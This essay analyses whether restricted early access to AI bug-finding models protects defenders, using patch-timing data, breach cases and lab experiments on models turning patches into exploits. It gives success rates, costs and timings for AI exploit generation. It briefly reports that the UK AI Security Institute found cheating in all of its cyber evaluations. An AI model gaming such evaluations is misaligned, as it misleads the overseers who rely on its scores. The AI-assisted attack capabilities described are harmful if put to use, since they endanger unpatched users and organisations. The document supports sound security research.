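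Defenders can predict to some extent which flaws attackers will exploit. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, advise Microsoft's customers to rank flaws by the likelihood of exploitation, how exposed the system is and how much damage a break-in could do. The product category also helps. Nearly half of the 495 flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 were in content management systems (163) or network edge devices such as firewalls (68), according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

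Publicity is a much weaker signal of attacks. Mandiant's analysts found that 72% of flaws disclosed in 2023 with a public exploit had no known attacks, as did 58% of those covered by the media.

The low share could also change. The number of flaws attacked soon after publication has stayed flat while the number published has soared. This suggests that attackers already had more flaws than they could use and lacked the skilled labour to turn them into working attacks. Help Net Security described two cases from 2023 that fit this. Attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was available. They took much longer to exploit a more difficult flaw in Fortinet's firewall software, even though it got immediate attention and public exploits.

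If AI models make hard-to-exploit flaws easy to exploit, the share of flaws that attackers use should go up. Keeping such a model away from attackers would then be worth more than the 1.4% implies. This benefit comes from withholding the model's ability to write exploits, so it would exist even if defenders found no new flaws with the model.

### What attackers have done with AI

In 2025, AI played a small part in break-ins. Kutscher wrote that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Exploits of any kind were the way in for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. In Rapid7's cases the share was 24.6%, compared with 43.9% for accounts with missing or weak multi-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone). Even a perfect lead in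 bug-finding would not have directly prevented the other two-thirds to three-quarters of these intrusions.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first known zero-day exploit built with AI. Criminal groups planning a mass attack had a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. Google's analysts found the script, worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw, and believe they may have stopped the attack before it started. The attackers would also have needed valid passwords, which limits the damage the flaw could have done by itself.

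The analysts had high confidence that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though they didn't think it was Google's own Gemini. They pointed to the script's tidy textbook style and long explanatory notes, which are typical of AI-written code, and to a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is strong evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. The analysts also noted that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss.

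A lead for defenders would have had a fair chance of helping here. The software was open source and the flaw was of a kind that AI finds well, so a defender with a strong model and a reason to check this program could have found it too. The criminals used a model they could already get, so they didn't need to wait for a restricted one.

State-linked groups have mostly used AI in ways that fit the growth in N-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check published exploits, which gave it more exploits than it could practically have managed by hand. Groups linked to China told models to act as security experts and look for flaws in routers and other devices.

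In November 2026 Google reported an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them, as Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, described. This makes the explanation that Google's analysts had floated in September more plausible. (The section on experiments covers how fast current models do this in the laboratory.)

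### Which attacks a lead could have pre-empted

WannaCry and Citrix Bleed are two well-known cases from before attackers had capable AI. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch on 14 March. It used a US National Security Agency exploit that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. If the number of unpatched systems halved every 43 days, 39% would still have been vulnerable after 59 days.

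No lead in finding flaws would have helped the worm's victims or WinRAR's later victims. Patching within a month would have protected the worm's victims, as would switching off the outdated file-sharing protocol that it used.

Citrix Bleed was a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler devices, which many companies use to handle remote logins. Citrix released the patch on 10 October 2023, and mass attacks began about two weeks later, once researchers had published a working exploit. At the same half-life, about 80% of systems would still have been vulnerable by then. But Mandiant found that some attackers had been using the flaw since late August. To protect those first victims, defenders would have had to find the flaw, fix it and install the patch more than six weeks earlier than they did.

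Patching also left attackers in control of any login sessions they had already stolen. Mascellino reported that Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, gave a similar warning about new NetScaler zero-days in September 2026, telling customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching.

Zero-days are the attacks that a bug-finding lead can pre-empt, but a short lead may not be enough. Going by Mandiant's mean, a patch released a week earlier would have come out on the day of the first attack, leaving no time to install it. When attackers already know about a flaw, a better model can shorten the time they use it unnoticed and protect later victims. In 2025, at least two groups exploited Microsoft SharePoint before the patches came out in late July, and an earlier fix might have protected some of their targets. Three more groups exploited it afterwards, against targets that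 could already have patched.

Being better at finding flaws doesn't help with N-days, but being better at writing exploits can help a little if attackers without the strong model need longer to turn the patch into an attack. Seven extra days would let about 11% more systems install the patch at a 43-day half-life, and about 90% at a half-life of 2.1 days. This mostly benefits organisations that already patch quickly.

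If attackers use 14 of every 1,000 flaws, VulnCheck's timings for 2025 imply that roughly four are first attacked on or before the day of publication, one within the next month and nine later. Finding the flaw first could have helped with the four, or slightly fewer, since VulnCheck warns that not every same-day case is a zero-day. For the one attacked within a month, defenders needed to install the patch within days. For most of the nine, monthly patching would have been enough without any lead, though some of those attacks may have started before anybody noticed them.

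The four probably do more harm than their number suggests. According to VulnCheck, 56.4% of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups used first became known through zero-day attacks.

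## How long organisations take to install patches

The 43-day half-life in the timing formula comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study that uses data from almost a hundred organisations. The figure is actually the median time organisations took to finish patching a flaw on every affected machine, counting only the flaws they finished. In data on individual machines, about half of those vulnerable to flaws that attackers already use get the patch within roughly three weeks, and around one in ten still lacks it at the end of the record. A lead of a few days falls in the early part of that patching period.

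### Seeing which machines lack a patch

Security firms such as Qualys run scanners inside their customers' networks and log each flaw on each machine from the day the scanner finds it until the day it's gone. This gives more detail than any other method, but the data cover only organisations that pay for scanning and machines that the scanner can reach. The firms also sell patching tools, so alarming numbers help their sales, and this conflict of interest applies to all the Qualys figures here.

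Scans of the whole internet include organisations that buy no security products, but they miss everything behind a firewall and work only for flaws that a remote computer can detect. Antivirus programs and updaters can fill part of that gap by reporting which software versions a machine has, and researchers use these reports to study browsers and document readers. Surveys are the weakest evidence because they record intentions. For example, 32% of UK businesses have a policy of updating within two weeks, but they may not follow it.

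Studies also measure patching time from different starting dates. Verizon counts from the day a scanner first finds the flaw, while Qualys counts either from that day or from the day CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalog. A patch may have been available for weeks before either date. A lead starts to help defenders on the day the software maker releases the patch, so neither method measures quite the right period.

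### Flaws still open when the study ends

Medical trials also have censoring, because some patients are still alive when a trial ends, and researchers handle it with survival analysis. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates for each period the share of systems still under observation that stayed unpatched, then multiplies those shares together.

Suppose a study starts with 100 unpatched servers, and administrators patch 30 of them in the first week. The researchers then lose track of 20 of the remaining 70 because the owners retire them or the data run out. Administrators patch 25 of the other 50 by day 28. The estimated share still unpatched on day 28 is 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%. Dropping the 20 lost servers would give 31%, and counting them as unpatched would give 45%. The method assumes that the lost servers would have been patched at the same rate as the others, which is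 doubtful if forgotten machines are the ones that drop out of scans.

*Aftershock* (2026) tracks security fixes from the main Linux kernel into the kernel branches that Google maintains for Android phones. In 188 combinations of flaw and branch, the branch was still vulnerable after the flaw was publicly disclosed. Google later patched 106 of them, with a median delay of 20.9 days. The other 82 were still unpatched when the data ended, and half of those had been open for more than 86 days. The 20.9-day median therefore leaves out 44% of the cases, including most of the slow ones.

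### What Verizon's median leaves out

Verizon combined scan results from more than 13,000 organisations, covering every KEV flaw that scanners had found in each one by the end of 2025, however old the flaw was. Organisations had patched 26% of these flaws on every affected machine, down from 38% the year before. They had patched another 58% on only some machines. The share they had not patched on any machine rose from 12% to 16%.

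The median time from detection to complete patching rose from 32 days to 43. This median covers only the 26% of flaws that were completely patched, because the others have no completion date. If Verizon had counted the others as unfinished, there would be no median, since organisations had completely patched far fewer than half of the flaws. The patching times come from 10,597 companies, about 3,200 fewer than Verizon used to count flaws per organisation. The missing companies probably hadn't finished patching a single KEV flaw.

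However, a flaw counts as "fully patched" only when an organisation has patched every affected machine. If each machine has a 99% chance of getting a patch, independently of the others, an organisation with 100 affected machines will patch all of them only 37% of the time. With 200 machines the figure is 13%. So Verizon's 26% is compatible with Qualys's finding that its customers had closed 91% of individual cases in roughly the same year. The 43-day figure also reflects the slowest machine in each organisation, and most machines get the patch sooner.

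The year-end cut-off also makes the completion rate look worse, because organisations had almost no time to patch flaws that scanners found in December. That was presumably true in 2024 too, so it doesn't explain the drop from 38% to 26%. Verizon attributes the drop to workload. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024. The queueing models describe this kind of overload.

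### A fast start and a long tail

Qualys introduced the term "half-life" to patching in its studies of customer scans in the 2000s, borrowing it from radioactive decay. The analogy assumes that machines are patched at a constant rate, so one that has gone six months without a patch is as likely to get it this week as one on its first day. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) still used that assumption in its model of cyber offence and defence. It set the average wait at 144 days, which gives a half-life of 100 days, though it acknowledged that some systems may never be patched.

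Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) has data that can test the assumption of a constant half-life. Its appendix, prepared with Verizon, covers 1.01 billion cases from four annual cycles, where each case is one KEV flaw on one machine. In the latest cycle, which ended in October 2025, 86% of cases were still open on the day CISA listed the flaw, and the rest had already been patched. The table counts those open cases as 100% and compares the share that remained open over time with the share expected from a constant half-life of 43 days.

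| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, Qualys data | Still open, constant 43-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 79% | 89% |
| 28 | 41% | 64% |
| 91 | 24% | 23% |
| 182 | 16% | 5% |
| 364 | 10% | 0.3% |

The constant rate is roughly right only at the three-month mark. In the first four weeks, the number of open cases fell at a pace that would halve it about every three weeks. At the pace of the next two months, halving would have taken 82 days, and at the pace of the second half of the year, more than 300.

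Assuming attackers can't work backwards from the patch, the timing formula gave 23% protection for a 30-day lead with a 14-day fix. Replacing the 14-day fix with the Qualys curve raises this to about 40%. For a 180-day lead, the same change lowers protection from 93% to about 83%, because the slow patching in the curve's tail has the larger effect.

The 40% figure is probably too high for flaws found through a lead in bug-finding. The Qualys curve starts when CISA announces that attackers are using a flaw, which is when administrators have the best reason to hurry. A flaw that defenders find first comes with no such warning. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis by the credit-rating firm Moody's of flaws disclosed over the previous two years. The median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers had exploited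 and 107 days for the rest. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* gives an earlier Moody's figure of about 59 days for flaws used in ransomware attacks, so administrators evidently put the dangerous flaws first. If organisations patch a newly found flaw at the 107-day pace, the 16 days left over from a 30-day lead protect only about 10% of systems.

Moody's reports much slower patching than Qualys, partly because its data covers different organisations. Moody's used observations from Bitsight, a firm that rates companies' security, so its data isn't limited to companies that bought a scanner. It also measures patching time from when a vulnerability is disclosed. I expect the average organisation's patching speed to be closer to Moody's figures, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to say how much closer.

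### How solid the tail is

The late part of the Qualys curve is less certain than it looks. Qualys divides by the same 527 million records at every point, and the 47.3 million cases open on day 364 nearly match the 47.1 million open when it stopped observing. So an unpatched case of a flaw that CISA listed in September, which Qualys had watched for only a few weeks, seems to count as open after a year. That would make the share still open late in the year look larger, and its decline slower, than they really are. Qualys expects late listings to have the opposite effect and slightly understate the share still open. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would avoid the problem, which affects the early milestones much less.

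In any case, some flaws stay unpatched for a long time. In the three earlier cycles, which have the same weakness, 18%, 7% and 5% were still open at the end. Qualys also tracked a 2023 WinRAR flaw separately, and about 15% of vulnerable systems still had it a year after disclosure. The section on case reports covers why some machines never get patched.

Attackers still target these machines. Verizon studied 991 KEV flaws that attackers had used in the past year and found that nearly half were attacked almost every day. About 80% of those frequently attacked flaws had received their CVE before 2024, so organisations had had roughly two years to patch them.

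Between the 2024 and 2025 cycles, the share of cases still open rose at every point on the curve, including from 27% to 35% at four weeks. Yet the average time to close a case fell from 32.0 days to 23.6. These results are compatible because the average covers only closed cases, so an organisation that patches its easy machines quickly and abandons the hard ones will see its average improve.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that defenders didn't slow down, since the median time to close a case stayed at nine days while the number of cases grew by 78%. The median is poor evidence for this because it leaves out every open case. Better evidence is that organisations closed 480 million cases, up from 285 million. Cases still seem to have grown faster than organisations could close them. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys has an interest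 in this conclusion because it sells automated patching, but Verizon reads the data in a similar way.

Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, meaning a maximum speed. In all four cycles, 58% to 63% of cases were still open a week after detection, despite three years of new tools and rules. If that were a real limit, a week's warning could never protect more than about 40% of machines. The pace more likely reflects how organisations usually approve and schedule changes, since some system owners have patched much faster when they had to.

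### Heartbleed and the Windows programs

On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that many websites used. The flaw let anyone read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites. According to the summary in *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites were vulnerable at the start, 11% were still vulnerable two days after disclosure, and 3% were after 60 days.

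The number of vulnerable sites therefore halved at least once in the first two days, and then halved about every 31 days. Administrators of the 500 most popular sites had all patched within 48 hours. Between one in eighteen and one in eight of the sites that started out vulnerable were still vulnerable two months later, about the same share as in the Qualys data.

The wider internet was slower to patch Heartbleed. Kudelski Security's *heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reports daily scans of every public internet address from 10 to 13 April. Of nearly 30 million machines that accepted encrypted web connections, 1.76 million were vulnerable on the first day and 1.47 million on the last. The daily drop shrank from 9% to 6% to 2%, though the last two scans fell on a weekend. The first scan came three days after disclosure, when the quickest administrators had already finished, so the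 data mostly cover the slower ones.

Most of these administrators had no advance notice of Heartbleed. They moved quickly because the flaw was famous, easy to check for and easy to fix. An early-access programme that finds hundreds of flaws can't create the same alarm about each one.

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tracked 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, including browsers, media players and document readers, which network scans can't easily see. It used five years of data from 8.4 million computers running Symantec's security software. Few of the vulnerable computers had been patched by the time exploits appeared. Dumitraș (2015), who co-wrote the study, concluded that exploits can be very effective even when they aren't zero-days.

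The study also found that one computer can contain several copies of the same flaw. Schneier's *Research on Patch Deployment* relays the example of a 2011 flaw in code that Adobe shipped in both Flash Player and Reader. The two programs updated separately, and the number of vulnerable copies fell at different rates. A user who updated Flash could still have been open to attack through Reader. Counting patched programs will therefore overstate the number of safe computers.

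These data are old, and many desktop programs now update automatically. But shared code is still a problem. A defender with a strong model may find a flaw in a widely used library in an afternoon, and then every product that contains the library needs its own patch and installation.

### Different systems, different half-lives

Patching times vary widely between types of system, which an overall average hides. Qualys compared 52 well-known KEV flaws and found median patching times under 14 days for desktops and laptops, where organisations have automatic tools. The median was 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software and 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic application server. It was 231 days for flaws in F5's network appliances and 232 for flaws in Cisco's IOS XE, the system on many of its routers and switches. These medians cover only closed cases, so the time taken to patch half of all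 affected systems is longer.

The table shows, based on the available measurements, what share of systems would have a patch installed by the time attacks began if its maker had released it one, seven or 30 days earlier. The shares assume a constant patching rate, except in the last two rows and for the websites, whose shares come from the two-stage Heartbleed curve.

| Class of system | Half-life or nearest equivalent | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
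|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating browsers and cloud services | 2.1 days (an assumption, not a measurement) | 28% | 90% | over 99% |
| Popular websites, Heartbleed, 2014 | Under 2 days at first, then 31 days | 32–55% | 59–82% | 76–89% |
| Managed desktops and laptops | About 14 days (Qualys, closed cases) | 5% | 29% | 77% |
| Business servers (Veeam, WebLogic) | 116–125 days (Qualys, closed cases) | 0.6% | 4% | 16% |
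| Network appliances (F5, Cisco) | 231–232 days (Qualys, closed cases) | 0.3% | 2% | 9% |
| Android phones, kernel flaws | Over 60 days in all eight cases (*Aftershock*) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Routers and modems past support | Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Browsers are patched fastest because their makers control the release and, mostly, the installation. Cloud providers have similar control, but even a well-run service may take a while to patch. Cloudflare updates its edge machines on a four-week cycle, which would reach about a quarter of them in a week if Cloudflare spread the work evenly. That share is closer to the table's figure for desktops. Windows Autopatch and Firefox's shorter release intervals, both covered in a later section, are attempts to speed up patching in the table's top rows.

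For managed desktops, a week's lead is useful but a day's helps little. Acronis data on Microsoft updates show national medians of four to 15 days, which suggests that some fleets patch faster than the table's 14 days. A fleet with a four-day half-life would patch 16% of its machines in a day and 70% in a week.

A lead of a day or a week makes almost no difference for business servers and network appliances, and a month makes only a modest one. Attackers particularly want these systems, and firewalls and login gateways are exposed to the internet. Attackers exploited most of the edge-device flaws among Qualys's 52 before disclosure. Finding such a flaw early could matter a great deal, but the patch alone would be too slow, so defenders would also need a mitigation.

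The phone row rests on only eight cases, so its zeros show little more than that patching was very slow. *Aftershock* also shows where some of the time goes. Across 201 cases that it could time, fixes took a median of 21.5 days to get from the main Linux source code into Google's Android branches, and a quarter took more than 60 days. Phone makers then had to build the fix into their own updates, and in half of the eight cases it took over 180 days to reach users, during which anyone could read the fix.

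A better model can only weaken the security of devices without support, because nobody will fix the flaws it finds. Between June and October 2025, Verizon's scans found 45,000 to 50,000 discontinued cellular modems whose management page was open to the internet. Many were at remote mining, oil and utility sites, where they are hard to replace. Verizon recommends separating them from the rest of the network.

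### Long leads that defenders didn't use

Defenders have sometimes had a long head start without help from AI. Attackers first exploited the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure. With a median patching time of 125 days, about two-thirds of the vulnerable servers would still have been unpatched by then. The average was 242 days because the slower half took much longer. A flaw in the UnRAR file-extraction tool went unexploited for 70 days, but organisations took an average of 178 days to patch it.

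For 88% of the 52 flaws, the average organisation was slower to patch than attackers were to exploit the flaw. The sample includes only flaws with well-documented attacks, so it over-represents notorious ones, and half were zero-days, which patching could not have stopped. The WebLogic and UnRAR cases are better evidence, and they suggest that 70 days of warning does little to protect servers whose owners don't patch promptly.

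Qualys also measures exposure in machine-days, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days they stay vulnerable. Its example is Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers triggered through Word documents in 2022. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and roughly 33,000 machine-days of exposure. About 12,000 of those came in the month between the first attacks and disclosure, 6,200 in the next 23 days, and 14,600 after that.

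If patching had started a week earlier and run at the same pace, each organisation would have saved 2,800 machine-days of exposure, or about 8%. Starting a month earlier would have saved 12,000. Machines still unpatched after day 23 accounted for more than that. Counting machine-days slightly undervalues early patching because it treats every day as equally dangerous. In the first month, state-backed attackers were choosing their victims, while ransomware groups joined later and attacked whoever was still vulnerable.

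## Experiments on how fast AI turns a patch into an exploit

The timing model assumed that attackers need half a day (W) to turn a public patch into a working exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's strongest model real patches for Firefox and Windows, and it took about that long.

### Eight exploits for Firefox, eight for Windows

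Xiao and colleagues collected 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. For each patch, the model got the public code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had neither internet access nor the original bug report.

The model first had to produce a proof of concept, an input that crashes the old copy but not the fixed one, to show that it had found the right flaw and could trigger it. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Project Glasswing's members received, did this for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first proof took 12 minutes, 13 were ready within 40 minutes, and the last took about three hours. The model then had to turn the crashes into exploits that run an attacker's own code. It succeeded on eight flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.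 Each of these times is the fastest of three attempts, and each flaw was timed separately, so an attacker would have to run dozens of attempts at once to match them.

Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it releases a version that contains them, and for these flaws the median gap was 19 days. The first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the patched browser came out, so every user would still have been exposed when attackers were ready, however fast they updated. The timing model counts W from the release of the patch, so W is about minus 18 days here.

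Turning a patch into an exploit is harder on Windows, because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The experiment used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each flaw lets somebody with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. For each one, the models got the compiled code from before and after the patch, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a comparison of the functions in the two versions and Microsoft's public advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the test machine with 18 of them, the first in 31 minutes and all within six hours, for about $2,200. It turned eight into full takeovers for $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

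It's less clear how long the eight takeovers took. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reports that the model finished all of them within 18 hours. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* gives 5.7 hours for the longest, but that figure may refer to the crashes. Both times are shorter than a careful rollout takes. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates business computers in stages, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices. Xiao and colleagues calculate that all eight exploits would have been ready before any of those devices received it. With a constant half-life of 2.1 days, 22% of machines would have the patch after 18 hours, so the timing model overestimates early patching in fleets that start slowly.

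The Windows results also cast doubt on Microsoft's ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which defenders use to help decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 13 of those 14, and with five of the other seven. A crash falls well short of a takeover, but the model also took over the machine with one of the flaws rated "unlikely".

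### What the tests made easier

The Firefox test targeted only the JavaScript engine. An attacker who takes over the engine inside a real browser usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. *ExploitBench* (2026), which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built from 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, also tests only the engine, but it is more realistic in one respect because it leaves the engine's standard defences switched on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview still ran code of its choice using 21 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, but Lee and Brumley checked the results.

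The Windows flaws were all local, like Copy Fail, so they help an attacker only after a break-in. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a remote attack, using 100 known flaws in 53 open-source projects. Each vulnerable program ran as a service on a separate system, and the AI agents got only the compiled versions from before and after the fix. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, triggered 88 of the flaws and exploited 20. An average attempt took about two hours and cost $28.

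Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilt them with the usual defences for compiled software, after which GPT-5.6 exploited only two. Some of that drop is chance, since they had picked the 20 because an attempt had worked once, and GPT-5.6 does not succeed every time. In a sample of 20 tasks that it tried three times each, about 12% of single attempts succeeded, but it exploited 25% of the tasks at least once. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 known flaws, also found that standard defences sharply reduce successful exploits but do not eliminate them.

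Xiao and colleagues also told the model which code changes were security fixes, and they prepared the reconstructed Windows code in advance, which took about two hours. Real attackers have to pick the useful fixes out of a stream of ordinary changes. *Aftershock* automated that step for Android phones. Its system screened fixes in the main Linux kernel and tried 152 flaws that looked relevant. It triggered 38 from inside an ordinary Android app and built working exploits for 17, with the phones' production defences on and using only publicly available models. The median success took 14.3 hours of agent work and cost $321. After some adaptation, 12 of 14 attempts worked on real Pixel phones. Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Google's Android security bulletins, so a phone maker that relied on the bulletins would have missed the other 14. An attacker would still have to get the malicious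 app onto the phone.

Wijayadi and colleagues measured directly how much the patch helps an attacker. On 20 matched tasks, GPT-5.6 exploited five when it had the patched program for comparison and two when it had only the vulnerable one. It triggered the right flaw in 18 tasks with the patch and 11 without it, and this difference is firmer evidence than the small difference in exploits. In the main test, across all models, the patch led the model directly to the flaw it exploited in most successful attempts.

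Cheating probably explains little of these scores, although the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found it in all of its own cyber evaluations. Xiao and colleagues reran the Windows exploits on fresh machines and had a grader look for tricks, and Wijayadi and colleagues read through the successful attempts by hand. AISI has also found that models solve more tasks when they get more computing power. Xiao and colleagues limited how much each attempt could spend, so the ten Firefox patches and 13 Windows patches that Mythos Preview failed to exploit may not be safe. W also varies from one patch to another, and an attacker who only needs some way in can choose the flaw that is quickest to exploit.

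### How far behind weaker models are

Xiao and colleagues also ran Anthropic's public models with their safeguards switched off, to see whether attackers without Mythos Preview could build the same exploits. Opus 4.8, the best of them, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at locating flaws from patches. It produced 11 Firefox proofs of concept and 15 Windows crashes, compared with 14 and 18 for Mythos Preview. But it built only two Firefox exploits and no Windows takeovers. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one Firefox exploit each.

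Restricting Mythos Preview therefore held attackers back in June 2026. Suppose attackers with Opus 4.8 can build a quarter of the exploits in half a day and need two weeks for the rest, about as long as the public exploit for Citrix Bleed took. With a patch half-life of 43 days, an average of 15% of systems would have the patch when the exploit was ready, compared with under 1% if attackers had Mythos Preview. With a half-life of 2.1 days, the average would be 78%, compared with 15% if attackers had Mythos Preview. These gains require the restriction to last two weeks after the patch is released.

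Other tests found a similar drop between the strongest models and weaker ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its files. Kimi K3 took full control in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

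| Test | Strongest model | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 18 Firefox patches | Mythos Preview: 8 | Opus 4.8: 2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 21 Windows patches | Mythos Preview: 8 | Opus 4.8: 0 |
| *ExploitBench*, 41 Chrome engine flaws, defences on | Mythos Preview: 21 | Kimi K3: 0 |
| *ExploitGym*, 898 flaws, defences off, two hours each | Mythos Preview: 157 | GPT-5.5: 120; Opus 4.6: 15 |
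| Wijayadi and colleagues, 100 compiled programs | GPT-5.6: 20 | Opus 5: 6; Kimi K3: 0 |

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, produced 120 exploits. This suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage over some public models was smaller than the comparison with Opus implies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a larger gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 when it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models as equal because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

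Most of those benchmarks measure exploit-writing. Epoch AI thought it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked open-source tool whose developers had already used several AI scanners. If Epoch AI is right, early access to the model helped defenders more with writing exploits than with finding flaws, though finding flaws matters more to them. Writing an exploit does help them confirm that a flaw is real, which saves reviewers time. But attackers who have the patch already know roughly where the flaw is and still need to write the exploit.

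AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which wrote one Firefox exploit. People relying on open-weight models therefore waited about four months for that ability.

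Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was much stronger. In August the company held back the model's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability and gave selected security partners access in the meantime (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. It also cites an October experiment by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information public at the time of each release. Across twelve security benchmarks, the paper found a typical lag of eight months, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up unusually fast. Even so, an attacker no longer needs Anthropic's permission, or a way round its safeguards, to use a model of roughly this strength.

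Once defenders publish a fix, attackers with an AI model that can turn patches into exploits may have a working exploit within hours, so defenders lose the secrecy that their short lead relied on.

### From a working exploit to an attack

As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, attackers with an exploit that works in the laboratory still have to find vulnerable systems, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Public records give some support to the view that laboratory results don't translate directly into attacks. Among flaws that CISA added to its KEV catalog within 90 days of their CVE record, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from record to listing has been two to five days in every year since 2022, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. If many attackers were already turning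 patches into exploits within hours, both times should have fallen.

However, the KEV figures cover only CVE records published up to mid-July, before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Most attackers then had models that built few of the exploits in these tests, so the record would also be flat if restricting Mythos Preview had worked. Google's count of newly exploited N-days did rise in 2026, as the section on real intrusions showed. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the records can't yet show whether defenders are keeping up or attackers haven't started using these models at scale.

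AI models can also do some of the later work in an attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. By July the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore drew conclusions only about small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

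*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a real case in which a single hacker of modest skill broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving them only vague instructions. Uren doesn't think open-weight models can run a whole campaign unaided, but he argues that they already make expert attackers faster.

The objection matters more when victims patch quickly. If an attacker needs another week to prepare the campaign, fast updaters can patch nearly all their systems in that time, but the week makes little difference to victims that take 43 days to patch half of theirs. It wouldn't have helped the Firefox users either, because an attacker who had recognised the first of those fixes in Mozilla's source code could have spent seven days preparing and still struck 11 days before the patched browser came out.

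## How long a flaw stays known only to its finder

Until somebody releases a patch, attackers have to find a flaw on their own. Much of the value of a bug-finding lead therefore depends on rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same flaw. The timing formula assumed that attackers find every flaw the defenders found on the day they get the same model. If they find only half of them, a 30-day lead prevents half as many attacks as the formula implies.

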